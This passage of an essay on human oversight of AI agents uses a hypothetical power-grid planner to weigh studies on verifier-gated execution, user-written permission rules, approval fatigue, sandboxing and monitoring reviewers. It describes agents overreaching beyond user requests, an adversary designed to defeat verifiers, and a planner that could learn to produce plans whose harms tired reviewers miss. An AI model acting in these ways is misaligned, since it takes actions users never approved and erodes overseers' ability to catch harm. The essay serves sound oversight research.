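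A veto also means that a plan runs, rather than stops, when nobody is there to respond. The company would save the £200,000 a year it loses when engineers fail to sign, but a plan would still run on the night attackers cut off the control room. A veto is therefore better suited to plans that the company can easily undo. The write-up of the experiment on permission rules, described below, similarly suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, but the experiment did not test this.

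### A second check with different assumptions

A program can review all 10,000 plans without getting tired. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checks on battery schedules and on unit commitment, the choice of which power stations to run and when. An AI drafts several steps, and a trusted verifier simulates them and stops at the first unsafe one. A second test cuts off the draft where it becomes too expensive. If no step passes, a conventional optimisation program, the solver, supplies the next one.

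One language model broke a constraint in 98 per cent of episodes when it controlled the battery directly, and in none when its steps had to pass the verifier. Zhou and colleagues also tested an adversary that knew how the checks worked and planned every step to cause a violation. The controller used the solver every time, so the attack removed the speed advantage of using an AI but broke no constraints.

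The design replaces individual steps, whereas the grid company abandons a whole day's plan, which costs £2,000. If the company could repair only the part in doubt, false alarms from people or programs would cost much less.

However, one test checks safety and the other checks cost. A wrong line rating in the constraints would introduce errors into both the verifier and the solver. The grid company needs a second check of the same property that uses different assumptions, such as one that allows the solar farms any combination of outputs and takes line ratings from the network operator's records.

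Even this check can't find a harm that neither specification mentions. It may also become less independent over time, because each time the checks disagree, somebody may resolve it by copying data from one to the other. Disagreements also need human decisions. If the checks disagree on 5 per cent of plans, that is 500 decisions a year, as many as under flagged sign-off, but these are easier because the engineer has a specific claim to investigate.

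### An experiment on rules written in advance

People could plausibly control an AI better by deciding earlier and less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this idea with users of a simulated AI assistant.

Yan recruited US residents aged 18 to 90 through a testing service in August 2026 and excluded people who worked in the software industry. The analysis includes 113 participants, who received $10 each for about 11 minutes. They all supervised the same 18 actions over one day, in which the assistant tidied an inbox and arranged a trip. The user's requests required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

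Participants worked under one of three conditions:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had help from an AI model that let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five actions were outside these categories and ran automatically.

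| | Approved every action | Model decided first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people helped by the model (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

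Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision until later. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Under these rules, the assistant asked participants about 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out.

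Firm rules blocked a larger share of overreaching actions than users did when asked. The "do it automatically" and "never" rules together covered 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31, or 67 per cent. When the assistant asked, users blocked 33 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because stricter people were presumably more likely to choose "never", and 20 of the 31 blocks were for private information. But for private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask me first".

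Before the task, participants also said what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. Those who answered "never" later had to decide on the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. They were stricter in advance, though they may have had good reasons to change their minds.

The assignment was not fully random because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only, to bring it closer to the size of the others. Among the 94 participants from the initial randomised sample, the gap between people who wrote rules and people who approved every action was larger, at 25 points.

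### What the experiment means for expert audits

The experiment is poor evidence against deciding early, because most participants put off the decision. It is better evidence that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. People helped by the model received 10 prompts, seven of them for overreach, but blocked slightly less overreach than people who received 18. This is discouraging for flagged sign-off, but overreach was common in every group, so the experiment doesn't test whether flagging helps when defects are very rare.

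This study can't show how well specialists would audit a formal specification. The participants were laypeople who wrote four broad rules in a few minutes, with nothing at stake and no proofs. A rule about spending money can't distinguish the airport ride the user requested from the lounge pass nobody wanted. A specification for the grid can be much more precise, and its auditors could run simulations to see what each version permits. The capture-the-flag study is closer to a specification audit, but its participants were also new to the task.

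The habit of postponing decisions could still carry over. Suppose the auditors can't agree on how long the AI may cut off a home with medical equipment. They can forbid it, set a limit, or write "refer to the engineer". A verifier can prove that a plan meets either of the first two rules. The third leaves the hardest question to one engineer late in the evening, though the auditors may feel they have dealt with it. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send back to them, and how often. The company could show its auditors how many of last year's plans each "refer" clause would have sent to an engineer.

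### Fatigue and security in existing approval systems

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 working agent systems and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 systems prompt the user for approval while the agent works. Wang, Li and Tian judged qualitatively, without a user study, that none of the kinds of safeguard they surveyed combines strong security with little effort from the user.

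The usual ways of reducing fatigue have drawbacks. An "always allow" button removes later prompts but widens what the agent can do, and only two of the systems let users narrow these permissions again. Flagged sign-off could loosen in the same way. The company might exempt outages that affect fewer than 50 customers because engineers always approve them, then raise the limit to 200 a year later.

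Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about asking for approval only when an action looks risky. They report that RTBAS, a research prototype that does this, stopped every targeted attack with a 2 per cent loss of usefulness. None of the systems they surveyed had adopted it.

Another option is to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. This reduces interruptions, but a harmful step may not be visible in an outline. An engineer who signs off on a certified plan is also approving it as a whole. This is reasonable for line loads, which the proof covers, but not for the street that loses power because of a switch left open the day before. The grid could have a second check like Devin's, comparing the day's events with the plan the engineer signed.

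Limiting what an agent can reach has produced the largest reported reduction in prompts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. The sandbox restricts which files Claude Code can change and which servers it can contact. The agent works freely inside these limits and asks before crossing them.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the 84 per cent reduction in prompts or report whether people caught more dangerous actions afterwards. If every dangerous action crosses the boundary, such actions become about six times as common among the remaining prompts. But nobody reviews any dangerous actions that an agent can take inside the boundary. Anthropic has since written that many of its most surprising security failures have involved the limits on an agent's access.

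On the grid, the company could set the controllers to open a switch that supplies homes only if somebody had signed for it. This limit would hold even if the world model was wrong. The company would have to choose the switches carefully, since opening either switch 9 or switch 14 alone leaves the street with power.

Deciding early seems best for recurring questions that can be settled in writing, such as line ratings and which customers must keep their supply. It can't replace a decision that depends on which repair crews are available tonight, or an unforeseen choice between two safe plans. Deciding less often helps only if something else covers the plans that people no longer review.

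### Keeping the remaining reviewers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They propose many remedies but test none of them. For most, they cite earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation. They identify two as new: checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire.

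Deliberate friction makes a reviewer think before she can approve. For example, the engineer might have to write down which homes she expects to lose power before she sees the summary, or name the assumption her approval depends on. The radiotherapy trials with checklists offer weak, indirect evidence that this helps. But answering the same question every night can become routine. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

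Rotation and breaks may help with tiredness and boredom, but not with the rarity of defects. Rotating engineers between regions could even lower the detection rate, because a newcomer wouldn't know that a particular substation gives odd readings.

Separating roles means the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approving a plan. Engineers who refuse a plan now face extra work, and having someone else run the fallback plan would spare them this work. Nobody appears to have tested this for certified plans, but it takes few resources and doesn't depend on the engineer staying alert.

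Monitoring reviewers well is harder. The company could watch for shorter reviews or fewer refusals, but either could be a reasonable response to better proofs. A long review may also not be a careful one, since an engineer could leave the page open while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game them.

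Planting known errors is the best-tested way to monitor reviewers, since Anthropic and several radiotherapy groups have measured detection with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. That would be too sensitive for the grid, because an engineer who catches 30 per cent of defective plans would miss seven of every ten planted errors and trigger a response each time. The company would have to look for a fall in her detection rate over many planted errors.

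They also warn that systems trained on people's approvals may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept. If the grid company rewarded its planner whenever engineers signed off on a plan, the planner could learn to write plans whose harms engineers tend to miss. The company can avoid this by keeping sign-off decisions out of the planner's training data and sending the engineers' reasons for refusing plans to the auditors instead.
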